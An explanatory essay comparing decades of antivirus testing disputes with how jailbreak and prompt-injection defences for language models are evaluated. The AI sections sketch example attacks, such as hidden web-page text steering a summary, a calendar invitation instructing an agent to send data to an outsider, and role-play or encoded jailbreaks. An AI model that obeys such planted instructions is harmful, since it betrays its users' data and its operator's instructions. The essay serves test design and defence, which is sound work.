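# Antivirus Testing Disputes and Their Lessons for Standardizing AI Security Evaluations

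## How antivirus products and AI defences are tested

Antivirus software tries to detect malicious programs, or malware, and stop them before they do damage. Buyers cannot easily judge how well it works. In *Real World Anti-Virus Product Reviews and Evaluations*, a survey from about 1996, Gordon and Ford pointed out that a user who has never seen a virus may own a product that misses them. Laboratories, magazines and researchers therefore test the products, and vendors have disputed the results for more than thirty years.

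Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests, and other companies sell software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers test these defences by attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed. Some antivirus testing laboratories now test AI defences this way too.

### How an antivirus product recognises malware

The oldest method relies on signatures. An analyst at the vendor finds something that identifies a known malicious file, such as a sequence of bytes inside it or a fingerprint computed from the whole file. The vendor sends the signature to its customers, and the scanner on each computer checks files against the signatures it has received, both when the user starts a scan (on-demand scanning) and whenever someone downloads, opens or runs a file (on-access scanning). The method is quick and rarely flags a harmless file,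 but someone must have found the malware first. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, which the US standards agency issued in 2013, describes antivirus products as looking mainly for characteristics of known malware. That works very well on malware vendors have already seen, but much less well on malware tailored to one victim.

The other problem was the growing number of malicious files. The German laboratory AV-Test received about 330,000 unique samples (individual malicious files used in tests) in 2005 and almost 5.5 million in 2007. Seltzer (2008) reported these figures in the column *The Anti-Malware Industry Tries to Save Itself* and thought that writing signatures ever faster was bound to fail eventually.

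Vendors have added detection methods that work even when they have not seen the exact file before. Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus lists more than a dozen detection engines, and a new file can pass through several of them. Suppose someone downloads a program that no vendor has a signature for. General rules, called heuristics, compare its features with those of known malware. An emulator runs it inside a simulated computer, which exposes code that the author had hidden by packing. If the product is still unsure, it sends a description of the file, or the file itself, to the vendor's servers, and it can hold the program back for the few seconds it takes to get an answer. If the program does run, behaviour monitoring tracks its actions and blocks sequences typical of an attack.

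A product's verdict on the same file can change with the internet connection, the data on the vendor's servers that day, and whether the tester lets the file run.

### A basic test

In a basic test, the tester exposes each product to a set of malicious samples and counts how many it stops. The tester then repeats this with harmless files to count false positives, which are legitimate content or activity that the product treats as malicious.

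For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives installed 20 consumer products with default settings on up-to-date Windows 11 systems in March 2026 and gave each product the same 10,000 samples. It chose the samples with the help of data on current threats to users, and grouped near-identical variants so that no one piece of malware dominated the set. Each product first scanned the files, both offline and online. The laboratory then ran any samples the scans had missed, with the internet connected, so that products could also detect malware by its behaviour. It recorded a miss if a product failed to prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time, but gave half a point if the product left the decision to the user and the worst choice let the malware alter the system.

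Five of the 20 results from AV-Comparatives show how the counts relate to one another:

| Product | Detected, offline scan | Detected, online scan | Blocked in all (of 10,000) | False positives | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 9,998 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 9,997 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 9,993 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 9,917 | 54 | Tested |
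| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 9,909 | 8 | Tested |

Panda's scanner recognised little more than half of the samples offline, but the product blocked over 99% of them when it could reach the vendor's servers and monitor the files as they ran. An advertiser could accurately quote 56%, 88% or 99% for the same product in the same month. Reporting the overall count of blocked samples as a percentage also makes every product look good. All 20 products blocked more than 99% of the samples, but the number of infected machines ranged from 2 to 91.

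F-Secure tied with TotalAV for the best protection score, but both lost the top award because of their false positives. The tie is unsurprising, since both products use the detection engine of a third company, Avira. False positives are penalized because a vendor can increase detections by accepting more of them. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) calls a high malware score "effortless" for a product with lax rules. Three decades earlier, Gordon and Ford had proposed checking any test design by considering how it would score a trivial script that declares every file infected, which would win a test that counts only detections.

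### Who tests, and who pays

Vendors want scores they can advertise and the tester's data, because they can use a list of missed samples to fix their products. Laboratories need income and readers' trust. Magazines want to publish a ranking with a winner but seldom have the expertise or virus collection to produce one, so they commission a laboratory. In the 1990s, they also borrowed samples from vendors. Buyers want to know which product to install, and most expect that information for free.

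The same test data can serve different interests. In *The (testing) world turned upside down*, Harley (2017) recalls a case in which magazines in two countries used the same laboratory test, but one ranked a product first and the other ranked it last. Harley worked for a vendor, ESET, so he is not neutral, but he criticizes vendors as well as testers. He notes that vendors routinely test rival products internally, and nobody objects until the marketing department publishes selected results. A vendor that commissions an outside test may set the method and decide which results are published. Harley calls a test independent only if no single vendor shapes it.

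A comparative test ranks products, while a certificate shows only that a product met a minimum standard. AV-Comparatives' *List of AV Testing Labs* warns that certification reports don't usually disclose how many attempts a product needed, and that some certificates may prove little more than the vendor's ability to pay. AV-Comparatives competes with the labs it is describing, but its point about undisclosed attempts is valid regardless.

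Much of the money for testing comes from the vendors. In 2008 AV-Comparatives announced a participation fee, which covered the use of its awards in marketing and access to the samples a product had missed. It now describes entry to its public tests as free, and charges for feedback, consultancy and the right to use its logos. AV-Comparatives' *Fee structure* says that the fee does not influence results and that all major testers sell such services. The British laboratory SE Labs also funds its comparative tests through consultancy for vendors. It decides whether to publish before a test begins, so a vendor that does badly cannot have the result suppressed. By contrast, NSS Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that the American laboratory bore all the costs of its group tests, that vendors paid nothing, and that readers who wanted to know which laboratory to trust should "follow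 the money".

The worry has some basis. Harley describes one tester that charged vendors to see the full report, to get errors corrected and to obtain the samples they had supposedly missed. The tester then had them sign an agreement that barred nearly all public criticism of the test. Harley quotes the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, who thinks the people who use the results should pay for them. Harley agrees in principle but doubts that enough of them ever would.

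### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attack success rate

A language model acts on the text it receives, so an attack on it can be ordinary writing. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train an AI homework tutor never to give finished answers. If a pupil asks for a scene from a school play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the tutor writes it with the answers included, the pupil has jailbroken the tutor.

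Prompt injection means planting instructions in what a model reads so that it acts against the wishes of its user or its operator (the business that set it up). In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. For example, a shop tells its assistant to discuss only orders, and a customer tells it to ignore that and write a poem. Direct prompt injection is close to jailbreaking, and the same wording may work for both, but a jailbreak overrides the developer's training rather than the operator's instructions.

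Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material that it fetches in the course of its work. Someone asks an assistant to summarise a pancake recipe. The web page contains a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of syrup, and the summary recommends the syrup. The user did nothing wrong and may never find out. Syrup is harmless, but many assistants are now agents, which can send messages, change files and make purchases on their own, and the same trick can then give away somebody's data. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), whose June draft came from a working group of antivirus vendors and laboratories, lists emails, calendar invitations, support tickets and program code among the hiding places. (AMTSO is the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an association of the two trades.)

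A public test suite collects attacks of this kind into a fixed list that anyone can run. Each entry, called a test case, specifies one attack, its setting and the harmful outcome it aims at. For the recipe page, that outcome is the brand appearing in the summary, which a simple text search can detect. For a jailbreak, a person or a second model usually has to read the answer and judge whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reached its outcome, so 30 successes in 200 cases make 15%. A low rate is good for the defender, but as in antivirus testing, it isn't enough on its own, because an assistant that refused every request would score 0%.

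The same input to a model can produce different answers on different occasions, a complication that antivirus testers rarely faced on this scale. If an attack works one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of recording a success, while five runs have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of recording at least one. A tester could report either figure, depending on the method chosen, and a reader can easily overlook that choice. In its draft, AMTSO wants testers to repeat runs where the variation matters and to report the spread of outcomes, but it lets them decide the number of repetitions. A fixed list of attacks also leaves out adaptive ones, which an attacker revises after seeing how the defence behaves.

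### The model and the protection product

An attack success rate can describe a model alone, with whatever resistance its developer trained into it, or a model together with a protection product. A protection product is software placed around a model or agent to detect or block attacks. Vendors also sell such software under the names "guardrail" and "AI firewall".

Protection by the product and resistance by the model are easy to confuse because the user sees the same result. On the recipe page, the product might remove the hidden line before the model reads it. The model might read the line and ignore it. Or the model might follow it, and the product might remove the brand name from the output. The summary is clean in all three cases, but in the second the product contributed nothing, and a buyer who credits it may lose that protection after switching to a weaker model. AMTSO therefore wants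 testers to record a model's refusal separately and to credit the product only if it demonstrably caused the refusal. Its guidelines do not cover the jailbreak resistance of a model on its own.

Laboratories have already begun to test AI defences. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* defines 32 scenarios covering checks on a model's inputs, its outputs and the documents it retrieves.

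### From virus collections to AI agents

Arguments over what belongs in a virus collection came early, and most later disputes grew out of them or beside them.

- November 1993: the magazine *Virus News International* prints a mock guide to rigging an antivirus review. One of its tips, which Gordon and Ford quote, is to mix corrupted and innocent files in with the viruses.
- 1995: the National Computer Security Association, an American certifier, starts to require detection of every virus on the WildList, a regularly published list of viruses seen in the wild, meaning on real users' computers and not only in researchers' collections.
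- 2000: antivirus specialists sign an open letter against reviews that use simulated viruses.
- February 2008: vendors and testers announce the formation of AMTSO.
- 2010: AMTSO publishes guidelines on false positives and on whole-product testing, which examines everything the user would have running.
- 2016: VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many scanners at once, begins to demand certification or independent reviews from any new scanner that wants to join, as Harley recounts.
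- June 2026: AMTSO releases its draft guidelines for agentic security products, with a public review that AMTSO (2026) scheduled to end on 20 July.
- 2 September 2026: AMTSO adopts and publishes the guidelines, according to AMTSO's *Documents*.

In both antivirus and AI security testing, a tester has to choose the attacks, decide whether the defenders may see them beforehand, and rule on what counts as a success, often while depending on those same defenders for money or data. If this arrangement caused the antivirus disputes, AI security testing should run into the same ones, and antivirus testers' remedies may help. If the disputes arose from the nature of viruses, much less will carry over, because jailbreaks are harder to preserve and retest. A laboratory can store a malicious file and run it again years later, but anyone can reword a jailbreak, and the model it worked on may be unavailable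 within months.

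## Choosing attacks that matter and checking that they work

A tester has to decide which attacks to include. In the early 1990s, testers usually included as many as possible, running each scanner over a large virus collection and ranking products by how many infected files they detected. In *What is Wild?* (1997), Gordon counted more than 10,000 viruses, most of which existed only in collections and had little chance of spreading. Researchers called these zoo viruses and testing against them zoo testing.

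Zoo testing can give a higher score to the scanner that protects users less. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 viruses, 200 of which are infecting users. One scanner detects 9,500 of the 10,000 but misses 40 of the 200. Another detects 9,000, including all 200. The first scanner wins the zoo test by 95% to 90%, although the second stops every virus its users are likely to meet. Enlarging the collection doesn't help, because few of the added viruses are infecting anyone.

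A 1992 study cited by Gordon had already found that a small number of viruses caused most real incidents. The magazine *Virus Bulletin* therefore built a separate test set from viruses that its readers and other researchers reported as spreading, and certifiers later used the WildList for the same purpose. Zoo collections kept a smaller role. A proposed British certification scheme would have required products to detect every virus seen attacking users, but only 90% of a zoo collection. This division seems reasonable because a rare virus may start to spread and a broad collection shows whether a vendor is keeping up, but the collection shouldn't count for more than the viruses already in circulation.

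### Broken samples

Many collections also contained damaged copies of malware, harmless files, and "intendeds", which were programs meant to be malicious that could not run. A test that treats every file as malware records a miss when a scanner correctly ignores a broken one. *AV industry commments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reported that participants at a 2007 workshop in Reykjavik reminded testers to use malware and not the "utter garbage" in some collections. *Analysis and Maintenance of a Clean Virus Library* (Bontchev) warned that keeping a collection clean was not trivial, given how many new viruses appeared.

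*AMTSO documents revisited*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, gives a hypothetical example. A 100 KB worm tries to infect a honeypot, a decoy computer that collects malware, but the connection breaks after 80 KB. The truncated copy ends up in a test set.

| Product | What it reacts to | Complete worm | Truncated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A signature in the first 80 KB | Detected | Detected |
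| B | A signature that needs the last 20 KB | Detected | Missed |
| C | A file size that doesn't match the file's header | Missed | Detected |
| D | The worm's behaviour in an emulator | Detected | Missed |

The truncated copy can't run, so it is harmless. A test that includes it rewards C, the only product that fails to detect the real worm, and penalizes B and D.

AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016), which the association first adopted in May 2009, explains how to keep such files out of a test. Ideally, the tester runs each sample and confirms that it does something malicious. The tester can log the sample's activity with monitoring tools, or let it run, shut the machine down and look for changes to the disk. Some malware behaves differently when it detects a monitoring tool. The packer that hides a program's code may also list running processes or install a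 driver, so the tester must discount the packer's activity before judging the program inside.

Testers who cannot run every sample should at least check that each one loads. For a Windows program, one check is that the file is at least as large as its sections combined, which would catch the truncated worm.

An easier method is to scan a collection with several antivirus products and keep whatever they flag. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016), guidance that dates from 2012, rejects this as a way to validate samples. A signature written for a working virus may also match a broken copy of it. Vendors sometimes add detection for files they know to be invalid, and products sometimes repeat each other's mistakes. If the same products then take the test, the samples will favour them.

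Proper validation is slow, and malware goes out of date quickly. A malicious web address may stop working within a day. AMTSO therefore lets testers run the products against everything available, validate the samples afterwards, and score the products only on samples proven to work.

AMTSO also advises against "padding" a test set with large numbers of similar samples, and notes that testers usually check samples less well as the set grows. Polymorphic viruses are an exception because they change form each time they spread. A scanner may detect some copies and miss others, so testers need many copies to measure how reliably it detects the virus. When Gordon visited the National Computer Security Association's laboratory, it had replicated only six of the polymorphic viruses in its test set. A competing scheme run by the magazine *Secure Computing* had a thousand copies of each one it had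 replicated. Near-identical samples are useful for measuring how well a product copes with variation, but a thousand copies of one virus should still count as one virus in the overall score.

### Test files and simulated malware

Testers without access to working malware have often used harmless imitations. The best known is the EICAR test file, a string of 68 printable characters that antivirus researchers devised in the early 1990s for EICAR, a European security association. According to *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010), a helpdesk worker was meant to be able to read the string out over the telephone, so that the user could type it into a file and see whether the scanner reacted. When run, the file only prints a message identifying itself. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* says that most products react to the file as if it were a virus, but usually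 report it under an obvious name.

The EICAR test file shows that a scanner is installed and running. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) points out that detecting the file doesn't prove the scanner can detect any real virus. A product that ignores the file isn't defective, because support for it is voluntary. One worm began with the same 68 characters as the test file, and many products reported it as the harmless file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition so that only blank characters may follow the string and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters.

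Virus simulators were more ambitious and caused more trouble. Doren Rosenthal sold one for many years on the premise that a product that detects a virus should also detect a simulation of it. But vendors recognise the same virus in different ways, so a fragment of viral code may contain one vendor's signature and not another's. Some testers used the simulator in comparative tests anyway. Vendors had to add detection for its harmless files to avoid losing marks, which improved their scores without protecting anyone. Harley (2017) complained of an "avalanche" of newer simulators, especially ransomware simulators, that differed little from the old ones.

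It is better to imitate malware's behaviour than its code. Spycar was a set of harmless programs that did things typical of spyware, to test whether a product would flag them. Its developers compared the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector, and Spycar to a harmless imitation of a real fire. Harley and colleagues agreed that such a tool could in principle help evaluate products, but thought Spycar itself was of limited use once vendors could write detections for it.

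### Harmless prompts in AI test sets

Public collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections have similar problems. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) reviews 12 of them and recommends four. HiddenLayer has a reason to find fault with free tests, because it sells protection against prompt injection, and the review ends by recommending companies like HiddenLayer. But anyone who opens the files can see many of the faults it lists.

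The largest collection, HackAPrompt, contains about 602,000 entries, many of which try to make a model print the phrase "I have been PWNED". A fixed phrase suits a competition because a computer can check for it, but printing it harms nobody. As a test case, it resembles the EICAR file. If the phrase appears, the attacker's text reached the model and changed its output. But the phrase is unlikely to trigger a refusal, so this result doesn't show that the model would follow an instruction to send somebody's data to a stranger. A protection product trained on such cases may also learn to recognise the phrase and little else.

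HiddenLayer tried to check its opinion of the data by sending prompts from four collections to three models, averaging 250 prompts per group. The models refused HackAPrompt's entries much less often than the malicious prompts in the better collections, which HiddenLayer takes as a sign that the models did not treat the entries as threats. The measure is ambiguous, as HiddenLayer acknowledges, because models also don't refuse attacks that succeed. Somebody has to read the answers to find out whether a low refusal rate means that the attacks are weak or that they work.

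Wrong labels inflate the counts of both misses and false positives. HiddenLayer found prompts labeled as attacks that only ask for toxic or politically biased content, without using any technique to get around a refusal. A product built to detect injections may let them through, and the test will record a miss. In one collection of 535,000 entries, some prompts are wrongly labeled harmless, so the test records a false positive when a product correctly flags one.

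These labels are also harder to settle than those for malware. In its 2012 guidance, AMTSO treated malware as malicious in every country and expected regional disagreement mainly over legitimate and borderline software, such as browser toolbars. Whether a political statement is biased depends much more on where the reader lives. An AI test set that includes such content needs a stated policy on what the model should refuse, or the labels will reflect only their writers' opinions.

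The size of a collection can also mislead. One collection with 535,000 entries is a repackaged version of HackAPrompt, and a tester who pools several collections may count one attack many times. If 60 out of 100 test cases are rewordings of a single role-play jailbreak, a filter that recognises only that role-play scores 60%. The rewordings are still useful because, like copies of a polymorphic virus, they show whether the filter can cope with small changes. A tester can keep them all, count them as one attack, and report what share of the versions got through.

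### AMTSO's rules for valid test cases

AMTSO adapts sample validation to AI agents in its June 2026 draft on agentic security products. A test case should normally count as valid only if the harm can occur in the same environment when the protection product is absent, disabled or set not to intervene. If the attack fails without that protection, the tester may keep the case as a harmless control but should not record a miss.

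Suppose a tester is evaluating a security product for an office assistant that reads its user's calendar. The tester plants an invitation with hidden instructions to send a list of invented customers to an outside address that the tester controls. With the product off, the list arrives, so the test case is valid. With the product on, nothing arrives. The tester then turns the product off again and repeats the attack, but still nothing arrives, because the model's developer has since updated the model and the new version ignores the instructions. The tester can no longer tell whether the product or the model stopped the attack in the second run.

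AMTSO calls such a case inactive and recommends checking whether cases are active before and after the test run where feasible. A case can also become inactive because the attacker's server is unreachable or one of the agent's tools no longer loads. If the tester can safely replace the unreachable server and confirm the harmful outcome, the case remains active.

The attack in this test is real, unlike Rosenthal's simulation, because the assistant reads a planted instruction and sends the data. It does no damage because the customer list is invented. In its guidance on test files, AMTSO had doubted whether imitation malware could ever behave realistically enough for detection testing without being malware. AI testers have an easier task, since they can keep every step of an attack and replace only the valuables with fakes.

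AMTSO also wants testers to choose cases that reflect realistic harm to users and match what the product claims to do. Testers should avoid building the set around one model, one product design or one type of injection. They should disclose whether cases came from the tester, public research or vendors, and not give disproportionate weight to any single vendor's cases. A vendor is likely to know which attacks its own product stops best, so its cases could favor that product even if everyone acts in good faith.

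The draft leaves testers a lot of discretion. AMTSO puts no number on "disproportionate", and the words "normally" and "where feasible" allow for exceptions. The request to report how many cases came from each source may therefore be more useful than the limit, because it lets readers judge the balance.

### How 60 failed attacks change a score

Suppose a test contains 200 cases, and 60 of them fail even with no defence present. Of the 140 that work, Product A flags and stops 98 (70%) and Product B 91 (65%). Many of the 60 failures contain phrases typical of competition prompts. B looks for those phrases and flags 54 of the 60, while A flags 12.

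| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, 140 working cases | 30% | 35% |
| Attack success rate, all 200 cases | 21% | 24.5% |
| Share of cases flagged, 140 working cases | 70% | 65% |
| Share of cases flagged, all 200 cases | 55% | 72.5% |

If the tester counts harmful outcomes, leaving in the 60 cases raises both products' scores, since neither can fail a case in which no harm is possible. A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. If the tester counts flagged prompts instead, B appears far better than A, even though it stops fewer of the attacks that work. The truncated worm similarly made the wrong antivirus product look better.

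A tester who keeps all 200 cases can still correct for attacks that don't work by also running the cases without any product. The attack success rate is 70% with no product (140 of 200) and 21% with A. Dividing 21 by 70 gives 30%, which matches the share of working attacks that A lets through in the first row of the table.

A single unprotected run can still mislead because a model's responses vary. Suppose the tester kept those 140 cases because each attack succeeded once, but each succeeds only 80% of the time. If the tester then ran them against a product that does nothing, about 112 would succeed and 28 would fail, so the product would seem to have stopped 20% of the attacks. Repeating the unprotected run would reveal the mistake, since about 20% of the attacks would fail there too.

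### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

AMTSO's validity check works only if the tester can switch off the defence. Testers can't switch off a model's own resistance to jailbreaks, because the developer trained it into the model. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, instead compares the same model with and without the attack.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5, a draft from October 2025. For text models, the test begins with ordinary prompts on hazards such as violent crime, weapons and privacy. An automated evaluator judges each response, and the share of acceptable responses is the model's safe rate. The tester then applies publicly known jailbreak techniques to the prompts, including role-play, misdirection and encoding, and the same evaluator judges the new responses. The main result is the difference between the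 two rates:

Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

A model that responds safely to 90% of the plain prompts and 70% of the jailbreaks has a gap of 20 percentage points. Both runs need the same evaluator, because a stricter one in the second run would widen the gap without any change in the model.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the safety scores of 39 text models fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack, and that 35 of them received a lower grade on a five-grade scale. Five models that accept images as well as text lost an average of 25.27 points, but their test used different prompts and is at an earlier stage. The effect of each tactic varied widely between models. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights and did not name them, so buyers can't use the results to choose between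 models.

The gap can mislead readers who don't also see the safe rates. A model whose safe rate falls from 40% to 30% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 75%, but it is much less safe in both conditions. The comparison can also hide attacks that don't work. If a model cannot decode an encoded request, it may produce harmless nonsense and appear to resist the attack, while a more capable model understands the request and sometimes complies. Trying each attack on a model without safety training would help distinguish resistance from a failure to understand the request.

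The average also depends on the mix of attacks. If most of the test cases use role-play, the score mainly measures resistance to role-play. Version 0.7, from February 2026, addresses this with a taxonomy for single-message attacks. MLCommons describes this version as a method, not a benchmark release, so it contains no new scores. The taxonomy groups attacks by how they manipulate the model rather than by what the model produces. Each attack belongs to exactly one lowest-level category, so two testers should label it the same way. A tester can also see which categories have few cases and decide how many each should contribute.

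The one-category rule takes some work to apply because attackers combine techniques. A role-play request in encoded text could go under role-play or encoding, so the taxonomy needs a rule for choosing between them. One of the collections that HiddenLayer recommends includes prompts that combine all of the collection's techniques.

Balanced categories also don't show which attacks users face. MLCommons wants testers to select attacks with documented mechanisms, but an attack can be documented without anyone using it. A test set with equal numbers of attacks from every category could still resemble the "zoo" virus collections of the 1990s, which included many viruses that weren't spreading among users.

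## Keeping the test set current and unseen

Antivirus certifiers used the WildList from 1995 until at least 2021. Its viruses had infected real users, which met the main objection to zoo collections. But the viruses were months old by the time of a test, and most vendors already had copies, so a product could detect everything on the list and still miss much of what its users encountered that week. Public sets of jailbreaks and prompt injections can also become outdated, and AI developers can get copies before a test.

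### How a virus got onto the WildList

The antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the list in 1993 by asking colleagues around the world which viruses were infecting users.

Suppose a company finds a virus on its computers and sends a copy to its antivirus vendor. A researcher at the vendor, who is also a volunteer WildList reporter, submits the virus's name and a sample to the list. Because only one reporter has submitted it, the virus goes into the lower part of the list. When a second reporter submits it, it moves to the upper part, the only part that certifiers used. The two-reporter rule kept out one-off sightings and made it harder for a vendor to get an obscure virus listed just because rival products missed it.

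The July issue of *The WildList* (1997) combined reports from 45 people and excluded rumours. Wells's project grew into the WildList Organization, which also kept WildCore, a collection of samples of the listed viruses. According to Harley (2010), few mainstream vendors lacked access to WildCore by then.

### VB100 and the appeal of 100%

The best-known certificate based on the WildList was VB100, from the magazine *Virus Bulletin*. A product earned it by detecting every sample on the list without flagging any clean file. *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007) names two other certifiers that used the list, ICSA Labs (formerly the National Computer Security Association) and Checkmark.

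Under version 1.0 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, testers ran each product against a few thousand WildList samples three times, on both Windows 7 and Windows 10, along with more than 400,000 clean files. A single miss or false positive disqualified a product from the award.

Vendors liked the test anyway. In *The WildList: Still Useful?*, a 1999 conference paper, Bontchev counted two to three hundred viruses on the list and more than 43,000 in existence. One major vendor had publicly announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses. In principle, a product that detected only those, fewer than 1% of all viruses, could have advertised 100% detection.

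AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* reports that most of the vendors' technical staff at the 2007 Reykjavik workshop admitted that WildList tests were easy to pass and good for marketing, since "100%" looks better on a box than "98%". AV-Comparatives did not sell WildList tests and competed with testers that did, so it had an interest in reporting this.

Yet products often failed. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products missed the VB100 award in one round on Windows Vista, including those of McAfee, Trend Micro and Sophos. AV-Comparatives suggested several reasons: one false positive was enough to fail a product, the list still contained ten-year-old boot sector viruses, and some vendors didn't receive WildCore. Harley added that vendors don't abandon a respected certificate because it is too easy, and that some had left the VB100 because they couldn't pass it consistently.

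Bontchev's advice fits both observations. He would rule out any product that misses listed viruses, but would treat detecting them all only as a reason to examine a product more closely.

### Viruses that nobody reported

Bontchev worked for a vendor, FRISK, and was a WildList reporter. He thought the list missed a great deal, mainly because users contact their vendor only when something goes wrong. Alan Solomon, who ran another antivirus company, had tested this with an old virus called Cascade. Almost nobody was reporting it, and some researchers believed it had died out. When Solomon released a version of his product that could no longer remove Cascade, reports began to arrive in large numbers. The virus had been spreading all along, but products had been removing it without trouble.

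Another virus, Groov, uploaded a small file to FRISK's server each time it copied itself on a Windows 98 machine. FRISK received several hundred thousand of these files, from which Bontchev inferred that tens of thousands of machines were infected. Over the same period, he received two reports of Groov with the samples that the WildList required. That was enough to list Groov, but a virus on a few thousand machines might have produced no such reports.

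Dependence on vendors also distorted the list. FRISK's partners and distributors had their own reporters, so one incident could reach the list several times and look like independent confirmation. Vendors may also have withheld reports of viruses that their products missed. Bontchev suspected this with ColdApe, which sent taunting emails to the editor of *Virus Bulletin* from every machine that could run its script. After almost 15 weeks, the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites, many belonging to customers of the largest vendors, but no other reporter had mentioned the virus. Hyndman (2011), in *UK EMEA Lab Notes*, described a similar suspicion that vendors held samples back until they had a fix. Neither source proves that vendors withheld anything, but a list that relies on their reports allows them to.

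In *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007) found that only 11 of the 84 reporters named on the May 2007 WildList had reported anything. The list had gained an average of 13 entries a month since 1995, while their laboratory, AV-Test, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. Those numbers aren't directly comparable, because thousands of files can be variants of one program, but even allowing for this, Marx and Dessmann expected between 100 and 1,000 new entries a month.

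The WildList was also limited to malware that copies itself, which by then was a small part of the problem. Marx and Dessmann cite figures from the vendor Panda, which classed 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007 as trojans (malicious programs that don't spread by themselves) and 8% as worms. They also checked Microsoft's published rankings and found that only one of the ten threats its desktop products blocked most often was eligible for the list, compared with eight of the ten most active email threats. The list still described email threats fairly well, but criminals had moved to websites and downloads.

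In *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, Seltzer (2008) reports finding two Windows 95 viruses on the April 2008 list but, as far as he could see, no variant of Storm, the biggest outbreak of the preceding years. The two viruses almost certainly couldn't run on Windows XP or Vista, the systems for which most products were then seeking certification.

### Old samples that vendors already had

Delays built up at each stage. The organisation took about 40 days after the end of each month to publish that month's list, so the list for May 2007 came out in July. Many certifiers then tested with a list that was three months old, to give vendors time to add detection. Marx and Dessmann calculated that a sample could be five months old when a product was first tested on it. Gordon had described the same practice in 1997, when one certifier used lists two months old and another three.

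How much this matters depends on how fast attacks change. Suppose a test set covers every attack in use when it is compiled, and new attacks replace half of those in use each month. After *n* months, the set covers (1/2)ⁿ of current attacks, so a three-month-old set covers 12.5%. If a vendor has that set and adds detection for everything in it, and its product stops 60% of other attacks, the product would score 100% on the test but stop 65% of current attacks.

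| Age of the set | Current attacks it covers | Product's score on the set | Current attacks the product stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 100% | 65% |
| 5 months | 3.1% | 100% | 61% |

The score never moves. Anyone who sees only the third column would think that the product was perfect throughout.

Real attacks disappear at different rates. Email worms from 2004 were still circulating in 2007 because the owners of infected machines never cleaned them. If 40% of attacks persisted indefinitely and the rest halved each month, the three-month-old set would cover 47.5% of current attacks. But every product already stops the persistent attacks, so results on the set would still be weak evidence of how well a product stops new ones.

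In *Call of the WildList* (2010), Harley and Lee list participants' access to the test set among the standard objections, along with slow validation and the focus on self-replicating malware. Both worked for vendors, and they report that some vendors had withdrawn from tests that relied heavily on the list. Some vendors had WildCore before the test and could write a signature for each file, while others had to find the same viruses elsewhere.

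### The case for a verified minimum

Abrams described the participants at Reykjavik as "virtually unanimous" that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects users. The list's defenders mostly replied that it was never meant to measure that.

Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, made this case for *Virus Bulletin*, which ran the VB100. Hawes argued that no list could contain all malware, and that the WildList aimed for a limited set that nobody could dispute, made up of rigorously checked samples of malware that affected many users. Vendors shared samples so widely that nothing on the list should have been new to them. A single pass or failure therefore meant little, and buyers should look for a long record of passes. Landesman instead stressed that a certificate gave ordinary users a simple way to tell real antivirus products from the fake ones that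 fraudsters were selling.

On this view, early access to the samples is not a flaw in the test. If a vendor still misses a virus three months after receiving it, something is wrong with the vendor. A fixed list with stored samples also lets a second laboratory repeat the test. Cyren, a vendor whose researcher reported to the list, saw a reproducible standard set as the list's whole purpose.

The defence holds for the test but not for the way vendors advertised it, because a buyer who sees "100%" on a box takes it as a measure of protection. Customers of an AI vendor can likewise get less protection than its score on a public jailbreak suite suggests, even if the vendor doesn't cheat.

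Many critics of the WildList also overlooked the value of validating samples. Harley complained in 2010 that testers who gave up the list for more realistic tests had often stopped validating their samples too.

### Faster lists and live threats

In August 2011 the WildList Organization tried to repair its list by releasing an Extended WildList, which dropped the requirement that malware copy itself. Cyren's researcher called that requirement the one glaring problem, since less than 1% of the malware the company received could replicate.

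AMTSO built the Real Time Threat List (RTTL), a sample-sharing system that let testers download a file as soon as someone had submitted it (Zwienenberg, 2013). This removed the WildList's 40-day wait, but also most of the checking done during that time.

AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) reports that the system receives about 75,000 samples a month, of which AMTSO considers 90% malicious. The other 7,500 or so are harmless, broken or doubtful. Unless members pay for more, AMTSO can run up to 5,000 samples a month, or one in 15, in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. Testers who use the feed must therefore validate most of the samples themselves.

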